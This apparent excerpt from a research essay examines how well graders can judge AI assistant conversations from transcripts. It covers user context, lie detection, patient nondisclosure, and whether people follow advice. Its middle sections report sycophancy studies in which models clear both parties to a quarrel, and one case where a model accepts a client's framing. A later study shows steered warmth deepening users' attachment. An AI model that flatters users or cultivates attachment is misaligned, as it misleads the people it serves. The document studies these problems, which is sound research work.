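A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gives a more direct measure from real conversations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o to rate how severe the problem was. A grader also rated its severity from the transcript. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the same items, was 0.35. A value of 1 means the orders match exactly, and 0 means neither order helps to predict the other.

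The grader therefore did better than chance, but it often ranked the severity of problems very differently from the people who had them. The conversations lasted 20 minutes, longer than many exchanges with an assistant, so the users had time to explain themselves. Some of the disagreement may have come from users applying words like "severe" and "moderate" differently, and some from the grader misreading what they wrote. Facts missing from the text could also have contributed, and the correlation can't distinguish between these causes. Still, severity is a fairly basic feature of someone's situation, and a developer who relied on the grader alone would often have misjudged it.

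The psychiatry paper *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write in much the same way even though one is agitated and the other calm, or one holds a belief rigidly and the other could be persuaded to drop it. A reply that takes the belief seriously might reassure the flexible user but make the rigid one more certain.

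Alarming language does not reliably indicate danger. Morrin and colleagues write that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while a patient whose speech is disorganised and detached from reality may pose no risk to anyone. A grader that treats dramatic messages as signs of a crisis and short, flat ones as signs of calm would misjudge both kinds of patient.

They recommend assessing the user as well as the transcript. After a short conversation, researchers could ask the user how certain she feels, whether she would still consider evidence against her belief, how agitated she is and how strongly she wants to keep talking. They could later find out how she slept. Their article is a clinical argument and reports no test of how often graders misread a user's state. The argument fits what psychiatrists see in practice, where they can watch a patient's face and ask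 a relative what has been happening.

Models that write replies have a similar difficulty. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that read both text and images, with and without the user's background, and reports that none reliably worked out a user's hidden vulnerabilities from the picture and conversation alone. Without the background, the models gave stock advice, such as consulting a professional, and scored close to the minimum for fitting the reply to the user. The low scores are unsurprising, because it is hard to personalise a reply without knowing anything about the user. The models were also writing advice, and a grader told to look for hidden vulnerabilities might notice more.

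### Actors in the doctor's office

Doctors also give reasonable advice that doesn't fit the patient's life, which medical researchers call a contextual error. Suppose a man's diabetes worsens because his memory is failing and he forgets his tablets. A doctor who prescribes a stronger drug has followed the usual treatment for high blood sugar but missed the cause.

For *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver sent actors to see doctors who did not know which patients were actors, to find out how common such errors are. The actors performed variants of four scenarios. Some variants were medically straightforward, while others included a clue to a medical complication, a clue to a problem in the patient's life, or both. Medical Economics' *Physicians ignore patients' red flags* (2010) reports that the study involved 111 internal medicine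 doctors, and lists transport, money and caring for relatives among the circumstances at issue.

The doctors planned care without error in 73% of the straightforward visits. This fell to 22% when the right plan depended on the patient's circumstances, and to 9% when there was a medical complication as well. This was partly because doctors didn't ask enough questions. They followed up 51% of the clues about patients' lives and 63% of the medical clues, according to *Contextual and biomedical errors in medicine* (2010), a physician's summary of the study. They asked about half the clues to patients' circumstances but got under a quarter of the plans that depended on them right, which suggests that some doctors heard the answer and did not act on it.

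The method works because the researchers wrote the patient's circumstances into the script, so they knew what the doctor should have discovered. They also knew what happened in the room. Medical records provide neither kind of information. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, a later study using actors, cites findings that nearly a third of the physical examination steps doctors record never take place. A transcript shows what was said, but no script sets out the user's circumstances, so the grader doesn't know what there was to discover.

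Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, had real patients at two clinics for US military veterans secretly record their appointments. The doctors had agreed to be recorded but didn't know which patients were recording. Reviewers searched the medical records, and sometimes the recordings, for signs that something in a patient's life was interfering with treatment, such as missed appointments or blood pressure that was no longer controlled. They found 548 such signs in 403 visits.

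The doctors asked about 177 of them, or 32%. They asked about missed appointments only 17% of the time. Including cases where patients raised the matter themselves, the reviewers confirmed 208 underlying problems, such as being unable to afford pills or having moved to night shifts.

Some of the other 340 signs were false alarms. In other cases the doctor didn't ask and the patient didn't say, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was a problem. Even with a complete recording and the patient's medical record, they had to leave these visits out of the analysis. A grader usually has no medical record, and if its instructions require a score for every conversation, it can't leave any out.

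Where the reviewers could confirm a problem and later check on the patient, addressing the problem seemed to help. The original difficulty improved in 71% of the 96 cases where the doctor's plan addressed the problem, and in 46% of the 61 where it did not. The researchers did not assign plans at random, so doctors who adapted their plans may have differed in other ways or had patients who were easier to help. Still, the result is a reason to reward an assistant for finding out about a user's circumstances and using what it learns.

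A doctor can express sympathy without addressing the patient's circumstances. Weiner and colleagues describe a patient with high blood pressure who mentions that life has been hard since he lost his job. The doctor says he is sorry and that the economy is rough. A widely used system for coding medical conversations counts this exchange as patient-centred, even if the doctor never connects the lost job with the expensive drug that the patient has stopped taking. A rubric that rewards an assistant for acknowledging feelings could similarly give credit to a response that overlooks the user's circumstances.

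### Supplying the missing facts

A developer could try to supply the user's circumstances when the grader lacks them. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how learning more about the user affects a grader's comparison of two models. The study started with questions from five public datasets. Many of the questions were too vague to have a single best answer. For example, whether coffee is good for you depends on whether you have high blood pressure.

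For 1,881 such questions, language models wrote follow-up questions and possible replies, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Malaviya and colleagues then compared answers from three pairs of models. The models answered without seeing the follow-up information, so only the graders' knowledge changed. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Model graders, no context | Model graders, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
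|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 |

The winner changed in all three pairs with model graders and in none with human graders. However, Claude's original lead over Llama with model graders was only 0.3 percentage points, and the human figures are less precise because people judged 100 questions per pair. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model graders check answers against each stated fact, which magnifies small differences between the answers.

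Context also raised agreement among the model graders by 8 to 11 percentage points, and made both people and models less likely to justify a choice by style or tone. But GPT-4o invented a single plausible set of facts about the user for each question, and another set might have favoured the other answer. The experiment shows that a model grader's preference can depend on which user the context describes, but not which answer would have served the person who originally asked.

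A grader that receives no context may still, in effect, judge answers for a particular kind of user. Malaviya and colleagues had a model rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human raters agreed only weakly with the model about income (a correlation of 0.28), so that result is tentative. If it holds, graders are least likely to consider the circumstances of the people an assistant serves worst.

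Even true facts help only if the grader uses them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that judge whether a request is safe. When a request contained slang or news too recent for the models to know, a short explanation improved their F1 score, a measure of accuracy on unsafe requests, by about 10% on average. Instructions that contradicted the models' own standards of safety had much less effect. A judge told to treat a normally acceptable topic as unsafe, or the reverse, often gave the same verdict as before.

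None of this context concerned a user's life, and o3 did lower its scores when given Kempermann and colleagues' profiles. But those profiles came with detailed instructions to consider how each part of the user's life affected the risk, so a developer who only pastes a few facts above the transcript may see a smaller effect. Older assistants also made poor use of profiles. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on keeping its responses safe for the particular user described to it, with 32.2 out of 100. Newer models may well do better.

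For ordinary conversations, the harder problem is getting the facts about the user. A developer can invent a user for a test and know everything about her, but the woman who asked for a resignation letter didn't describe her circumstances. Some assistants now keep a memory of earlier conversations, which helps them respond but can make grading harder. If the assistant's memory includes her savings and signed job offer, writing the letter without asking questions is reasonable, but a grader that sees only the latest conversation would mark it down as careless.

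### When the assistant asks

It helps if the assistant asks about the user's circumstances. If it asks the woman about her savings, her health and her other job prospects before it writes the letter, her answers become part of the transcript, and both the assistant and the grader can use them. In the worked example about the inheritance, the assistant ended by inviting the driver to share how much he had received and what he owed. A grader can check whether the assistant asked such questions and whether its later advice took the answers into account.

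But the grader can't check whether a user's answers were complete. Suppose the woman replies that she has "about six months' savings". She doesn't add that half of that is for her mother's rent, because nobody asked about her mother. Her answer is accurate, and the assistant did what a careful adviser would do, but she has three months' savings to live on rather than six. The same transcript could have come from a woman with no such obligation.

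A user's silence is just as hard to interpret. If she says nothing about her health, she may be well or may prefer not to discuss it with a company's software. Asking more questions would reduce the uncertainty, but each one delays the letter she asked for, and some users would stop answering. Even a patient user can't report what she doesn't know, such as an illness nobody has diagnosed or her manager's plan to leave next week.

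## Whether what the user says is true

The woman who asked for a resignation letter may also have withheld something she knew. Suppose her employer gave her a written warning for missed deadlines three weeks earlier, and she doesn't mention it. The transcript then contains her description of a bullying manager but nothing about the warning, and the assistant writes the letter.

The warning could make the letter more or less valuable to her. If her employer was about to dismiss her, the letter may have helped her more than a grader would think, because resigning first may have kept a dismissal off her record. If the warning gave her three months to improve and she could have managed it, the letter led her to give up a job she would have kept.

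### Ways an account can go wrong

Suppose a user has received a warning at work. If the assistant asks about her record and she says it is spotless, she is lying. She may later contradict herself, for instance by mentioning "the letter from HR", but if she keeps the lie consistent, the transcript won't reveal it. If the assistant doesn't ask and she doesn't mention the warning, she has omitted it. Omissions are harder to detect because there is no false statement to contradict. At most, the transcript might contain an evasive answer or a story in which the manager's anger is unexplained.

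She could also be honestly mistaken, perhaps because her manager was friendly when he handed her the warning and she took it for an informal note. She would write the same sentence about her spotless record, and the letter would be just as risky for her as if she had lied. But she has no reason to avoid a follow-up question, so asking whether she has ever received anything in writing is more likely to reveal the warning than if she were lying.

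A user may describe only real events and still give one side of a quarrel. She might say that her manager bullies her and mention a warning as one more example, while the manager would describe four late reports and two patient conversations about them. Loaded words might be a sign of a one-sided account, but people whose managers really do bully them use loaded words too. If she quits and the manager was mostly right, she may have the same trouble in her next job, and leaving will have helped her less than it seemed to.

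Sometimes the "I" in the messages is not the person whose job is at stake. A novelist may want the resignation letter for a character, so nobody resigns and she benefits if she can use the letter in her book. She might say so, or the details might look staged. Another user may write as "I" on behalf of her sister, which a slip into "she" could reveal. Her facts are second-hand, and most of the benefit or harm falls on the sister. A developer may be testing the assistant by sending the same message many times with small changes, which no single transcript would show. A careless reply can help the developer most, because it exposes a fault.

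### What the text can expose

A grader can check a user's messages for contradictions. If a user writes that her manager has never put a complaint in writing and later quotes from his written warning, at least one of those statements is false. The grader can't tell from the contradiction which statement is false, or whether the user lied, misremembered or changed her mind about what counts as a complaint.

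A grader can also check claims about public matters. If a user says the law entitles her to a year's salary when she resigns, the grader can check her country's employment law, provided the transcript shows which country that is. Plausibility is a weaker test because some unusual stories are true, such as one about a manager who throws a stapler at his staff, and a liar can choose a more ordinary story.

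None of these checks would reveal the warning if she never alludes to it, because a woman with a clean record could send the same messages. They also can't show whether she believes what she writes. A grader could do better than chance only if people who lie tend to write differently from people who don't.

### Detecting lies from words

People are poor at spotting such differences. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo pooled results from 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Another meta-analysis, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A user who writes awkwardly might therefore seem dishonest to a human reader.

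Software has done better in published tests. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive, and estimated their accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are deceptive. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect an accuracy ceiling of 70 to 75%.

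Large language models scored about one percentage point below simple statistical models. Researchers mostly used them by prompting, which is also how most graders work. Smaller language models scored 3.5 points above the statistical ones, possibly because researchers had trained them specifically for the task. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, so newer models might do better, although earlier advances in language modelling had barely raised accuracy.

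Accuracy would probably be lower than even 74% on conversations with an assistant. About 42% of the reports used fake reviews. A quarter drew on datasets in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowdworkers, so a model could score well by recognising the source. Only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy fell by almost 5 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had learned from, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance when the subject changed.

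Most of the reports also dealt with fabricated statements, whereas the woman with the warning is telling a largely true story. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested truthful accounts with lies embedded in them. The best model, a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, classified 64% of statements correctly. If she only leaves out the warning, her account contains no lie, so a detector has even less evidence to use.

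A detector's errors matter more when few people lie, because most of the people it flags may be honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users lie about something important, and a detector is right 74.4% of the time about liars and honest users alike. It flags about 74 liars and 230 honest users, so about three in four flagged users are honest. At 64% accuracy, it flags 64 liars and 324 honest users, so about five in six are honest. A grader that penalised the assistant for trusting flagged users would mostly penalise it for believing people who told the truth.

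### What people keep from advisers

It is hard to tell from transcripts how often users hold back relevant facts, but surveys of medical patients give some idea. For *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked two online samples of Americans, 4,510 people in all, whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. Of the first sample, who were 36 years old on average, 81% said they had, as did 61% of the second, who were all 50 or older.

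| What they had avoided telling a clinician | First sample | Aged 50 or older |
|---|---|---|
| They disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| They did not understand the instructions | 32% | 24% |
| They had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| They did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| They did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| They took a certain medicine | 15% | 10% |
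| They took someone else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |

The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured, followed by not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was. People withhold serious matters too. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports that among people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault, at least a quarter in each group had not told their clinician.

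"Ever" covers a lifetime of appointments, so these figures don't give the share of conversations in which someone withholds something. The participants were volunteers and may have under-reported what they withheld. Still, holding facts back from an adviser is clearly common. The two most commonly withheld items concern the adviser's own advice. A user who disagrees with an assistant's suggestion, or doesn't follow it, might likewise thank the assistant and leave without saying so.

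People may withhold information from an assistant more or less often than from a doctor. Some patients kept quiet because they wanted the clinician to like them or didn't want to take up more of the clinician's time, and these reasons may matter less with software. But someone who doesn't want to hear how bad her drinking is for her has much the same reason to hide it from an assistant. Patients who worried about what went into their medical records might worry as much about a company storing their messages.

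### The same quarrel from both sides

Researchers can study one-sided accounts without having to show that anyone lied, by giving a model each side of the same dispute. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the forum's consensus was that the poster was not at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view, then asked 11 models to judge each version separately, answering only whether the writer was at fault.

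On average, the models cleared both tellers in 48% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and the smallest Llama model in 68%.

A model that tells each side of a quarrel that they are not at fault may be flattering whoever is speaking, or it may be responding sensibly to two accounts that report different facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang that audited the test, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. If a rewritten post no longer mentions that the writer shouted at his daughter, finding him not at fault may be a fair reading of what is left. Some quarrels also have no guilty party, and the test gave the models no way to answer that.

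Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the person it was talking to. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for one Llama model, and it rose from 67% to 68% for another. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the one-sided story. A grader is in a similar position, since it reads about the woman and her manager as a third party but has only her version.

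Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on 1,000 of the pairs with newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested each model both through its API, which developers' programs use, and through the website that ordinary users see. The table shows how often each model cleared both tellers.

| Model | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
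| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Klem and Peters ran each pair three times on the websites and got the same result every time for 91% of them, so chance explains little of the difference. They could not tell which features of the websites caused it. A developer would normally run a grader through the API, where the choice between these models makes a large difference.

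*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's favouritism towards the user from its response to differences between the two parties' accounts. The model always reads both accounts in full, and only their order and the labels "me" and "them" change. A developer could use the same design to check a prospective grader for favouritism. But an ordinary transcript contains only the user's account, and hiding the label "me" would not supply the manager's.

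A second account can show which of a user's claims are disputed. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), legal experts rewrote 461 court cases as the client would tell them and kept the court's findings separate. Models interviewed a simulated client and wrote a legal memo, which a panel of model graders compared with both versions. On average, 69% of the facts in a client's account were disputed in the court record. That share is probably higher than in everyday conversations, because these disputes had gone to court.

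In one pay dispute, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that included 95% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.10 out of 1 for how it handled them, measured against the court record. The model had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid him, without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus. A grader that compared the memo only with the interview would have found every claim supported.

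In the Reddit tests, models judged people, so the rates may differ when a model grades an assistant's reply. But a model can't judge whether the assistant was right to encourage the woman to leave without taking some view of her quarrel with her manager, and it has only her account of that quarrel.

### Taking the account as given

Graders can judge the reply as if the user's account were true. The hidden warning then doesn't affect the grade, and graders who disagree about the woman's honesty can still agree about the reply. Donabedian took much the same approach to a physician who relied on a pathologist's false reports.

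The grader should assume that her account is true but may be incomplete. If it assumed the account was complete, a question about her record would seem pointless, and an assistant that never asked would score as well as one that did. The grader also has to separate events from interpretations. It can accept that her manager criticised her in front of colleagues three times, but the assistant should help her examine whether this was bullying and whether she has to leave because of it.

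Graders may find it hard to tell whether a reply accepts the user's framing. Klem and Peters compared GPT-4o's judgments on this question with those of two people. On the 83 replies where the two people agreed, GPT-4o matched them 64% of the time. It labeled 52% of these replies as accepting the framing, while the people labeled 30% that way. Cheng and colleagues had found at least 83% agreement between GPT-4o and their own annotators using the same instructions, so a developer can't assume that either rate of agreement will hold for new conversations.

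Taking the user's word is risky when the reply would be dangerous if the story were false. Suppose a user asks how to get into her manager's email account and says he has given her permission. If he has, instructions may be harmless, so a grader that takes her word for it would reward them. It would also reward giving them to someone who lied about having permission.

Even for the resignation letter, a high grade doesn't show whether the woman was helped, because she has a warning and the reply may be excellent advice for someone who doesn't.

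### Everyone who might have sent the message

Another response is to consider everyone who might send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. In the email example, some senders have permission and others want to spy. Advising the user to have the manager or the IT department grant her access serves the honest senders almost as well and helps the spies very little. This standard counts harm to the manager, so it measures more than benefit to the user.

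For the resignation letter, let p_i be the share of senders in situation i, and b_i(r) the benefit that reply r brings them. The average benefit of the reply is:

p_1·b_1(r) + … + p_n·b_n(r)

Suppose 100 women send the same message, and 20 of them are hiding a written warning. The assistant could write the letter at once, or write it and suggest that she deal with any open disciplinary matter before handing it in. With invented benefits, the comparison looks like this:

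| Reply | Benefit to each of the 80 with no warning | Benefit to each of the 20 with a warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Letter with the suggestion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The suggestion slightly delays the women who aren't hiding a warning and protects those who are from a serious mistake. Given this trade-off, it is the better reply if more than about 4% of senders are hiding a warning, so the grader doesn't need to know the exact share.

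If the suggestion put many honest users off, though, the better reply could depend on whether 5% or 25% of senders had a warning. Neither the transcript nor Levy and colleagues' lifetime figures supply that number. The mix of senders also varies between products, since an app for novelists would attract more fictional resignations than a careers service. A grader that has to guess the mix may rely on stereotypes about who lies, and senders can change their stories once they learn which ones work.

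Even a grader who knew the right shares could not tell how much the reply helped this particular woman. The reply was the best one across all the senders, but most of them, the 80 women with no warning, would each have done slightly better with the letter alone.

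## What the user did afterwards

Even if the woman told the assistant everything, and the letter was right for her, she still had to do something with it. She might have handed it in on Monday or left it in her drafts for a year. She might have shown it to her manager's boss and got a transfer instead. The transcript is the same in all these cases, because it ends with her thanks.

Some users, such as someone who wanted a menu translated, have what they came for as soon as the reply arrives. But advice usually helps a user only if she understands it, believes it and acts on it, and the action has the effect she hoped for. Her next message might show that she misunderstood the advice or doesn't believe it, but it rarely shows what she did, because most conversations end before she has had time to act.

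Which advice is better can depend on how many people act on it. Among users with the same transcript, the average benefit of a piece of advice is the share who act on it multiplied by the average benefit to those who do, assuming it has no effect on the others. Suppose the assistant could suggest that the woman hire a lawyer and negotiate a paid exit, which is worth 3 to those who do it, or that she talk to the personnel department before resigning, which is worth 1. If 20% of users with her transcript would follow the first suggestion and 80% the second, the average benefits are 0.6 and 0.8. A grader that compared only the benefits to people who follow the advice would choose the first suggestion. To choose correctly, it would also need data on how often people follow each kind of advice.

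### Understanding the answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

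The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Some discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

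When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

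The table shows where some of the knowledge went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the drop in the last column came from people leaving out information that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the user's first message was incomplete. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

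At least about two-thirds of conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of users' final answers did. So in at least three conversations in ten, the assistant named a relevant condition and the user didn't include any in their answer a few minutes later. Users may have found it hard to pick out the relevant conditions because the models suggested an average of 2.21 per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Users did little to filter out the wrong ones, since only 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct.

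A grader that checked whether the assistant had named a relevant condition would have passed all these conversations. The assistant had named one each time, but the user had often not taken it in. A better rubric might check whether the assistant made clear which condition was most likely and what to do about it. The assistant could also ask the user what she plans to do, so that any misunderstanding would show up in the transcript while there was still time to correct it.

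Having another model play the user is no substitute for observing what real users do. Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Real people were also no more likely to name one in the scenarios where simulated patients did so more often.

The participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache might read the replies more carefully, or be too frightened to read them properly. Newer models may also ask better questions and give clearer answers, though Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better medical knowledge alone would help their users.

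### Acting on the advice

A user who understands the advice may still not believe it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice. A grader can assess the assistant's reasons from the transcript, which gives some evidence about whether the user will be persuaded.

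The UK AI Security Institute's trial, which supplied the severity ratings discussed earlier, gives the best evidence on whether people go on to act. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. In July 2025, each talked for 20 minutes to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers assigned participants at random to nine conditions. In eight of these, the participant discussed a problem with health, work or relationships. The eight conditions covered every combination of three choices about the assistant's instructions:

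- whether they put extra emphasis on safety;
- whether they asked for specific steps or general advice;
- whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers.

People in the ninth condition, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice. About 95% of participants completed this second session.

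Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, because the assistant made suggestions there too, about 0.4 per exchange. In the first group, giving the assistant personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two choices made no clear difference.

People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used graders to estimate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and there was no clear statistical relationship between the stakes and whether they followed the advice. Among those who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

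These are self-reports. Someone who received six suggestions and tried only the easiest could truthfully say she had followed the advice, and others may have said so because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Paid participants who expect a follow-up may also take advice more seriously than ordinary users do. The true rate among ordinary users could be much lower.

A grader that predicted "followed" for every advised participant, without reading any conversations, would have matched 75.6% of their reports. It isn't clear how much reading the conversations would have improved on that. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in the length of the assistant's messages between people who followed the advice and people who didn't. Following the advice also had no clear relationship with user engagement, measured by the number of messages, questions and objections, or with an overall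 measure of sycophancy, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery to more following. Users were somewhat more likely to act when more of the assistant's messages contained advice.

Participants' answers to a survey straight after the conversation were more informative. Those who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Those who found the advice surprising were also more likely to report following it, though to a lesser degree. Users sometimes type such things to an assistant ("I'll call her tonight"), and a grader should give them some weight. But the researchers asked every participant, whereas an ordinary transcript contains an intention only if the user happens to mention it.

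### Whether following it helped

The advice in the trial was mostly safe, as far as graders could tell. Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate thousands of sample replies for harm, then trained a small language model on those ratings to check the advice. The professionals often disagreed, and the researchers removed examples with large disagreements. The trained model separated safe from harmful replies with 96% accuracy on the kind of example that remained.

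During the trial, this grader checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any reply the grader flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all the assistant's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The trial can therefore show what happened to people whose advice had passed the grader's check, most of whom said they followed it, but not what happens to people who receive harmful advice.

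On average, people who received advice ended up no better off than the control group, who had talked about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up, combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one score. At the follow-up, the advised group's change in score from before the conversation was 0.02 lower than the control group's, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

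The paper describes the short-term effect in two different ways. Its abstract states that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, while its discussion states that conversations temporarily raised it. Both descriptions are based on a comparison between groups, in which the advised group's change in wellbeing immediately after the conversation was 0.09 lower than the control group's. That could happen if talking about a problem lowered wellbeing, or if talking about a hobby raised it more. Luettgau and colleagues think that the hobby conversations briefly raised wellbeing.

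Here too, people whose assistant had their personal details scored slightly higher at the follow-up (by 0.05) than people whose assistant didn't, but no higher than the control group.

An average can hide large individual gains and losses. The researchers used short screening questions for depression and anxiety to look for people who had become worse off. In each condition, roughly 6 to 8% of people got noticeably worse or crossed the threshold for possible illness, and the advised groups did not differ from the control group. This is reassuring about one kind of harm. But two or three weeks is a short time, especially for career advice, since someone who followed a suggestion to retrain as a nurse would hardly have started.

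At the follow-up, wellbeing had risen by 0.11 more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't. Those who followed it were also about one point more positive, on a five-point scale, when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. These figures alone don't show that the advice worked, because people who followed suggestions about their hobbies showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.17 in wellbeing and about one point on the scale.

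People who follow advice may feel better afterwards because acting on almost any suggestion is good for them. Or people who were already motivated to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some people may also tend to answer positively when asked whether they followed the advice and whether they feel better. Luettgau and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because nobody can assign people at random to follow advice. So learning that a user followed the advice and then felt better would not show that the advice was the reason.

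### A pleasant month

One conversation may be too little to affect anyone's wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of an assistant that behaves as if it wants to be the user's friend. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

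The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warm and chatty, and led it to express emotions and claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions by varying the amount, and randomly assigned each participant to one. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

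People rated the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points out of 100 after the first conversation and by 4 points after the twentieth. The warmer versions also put people in a slightly better mood immediately after talking, by about 2.5 points. At the end of the month, people who had used them were no better off in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others).

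The warmth did change how attached people felt. Users of the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future. Across all versions, 23% of participants liked their assistant less as the month went on but felt sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used the warmer versions instead of the colder ones.

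People who talked about emotions every day ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the assistant only once, those who discussed emotions for a month had about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics had better emotional health, so the emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, which makes this comparison less reliable.

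A grader judging from the first day's transcripts how much people enjoyed the conversations would probably have favoured the warmer versions, and users would have agreed. Neither could have foreseen that four weeks of such conversations would leave people's emotional and social health unchanged. Users did distinguish how helpful the assistant was from how engaging or likeable it was. They rated the warmer and colder versions almost equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who has to rely on users' ratings can learn something by asking about helpfulness separately.

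### Good practice, poor exams

Researchers can measure learning more directly than wellbeing, by testing students without the assistant. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each mathematics session, students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or any other help.

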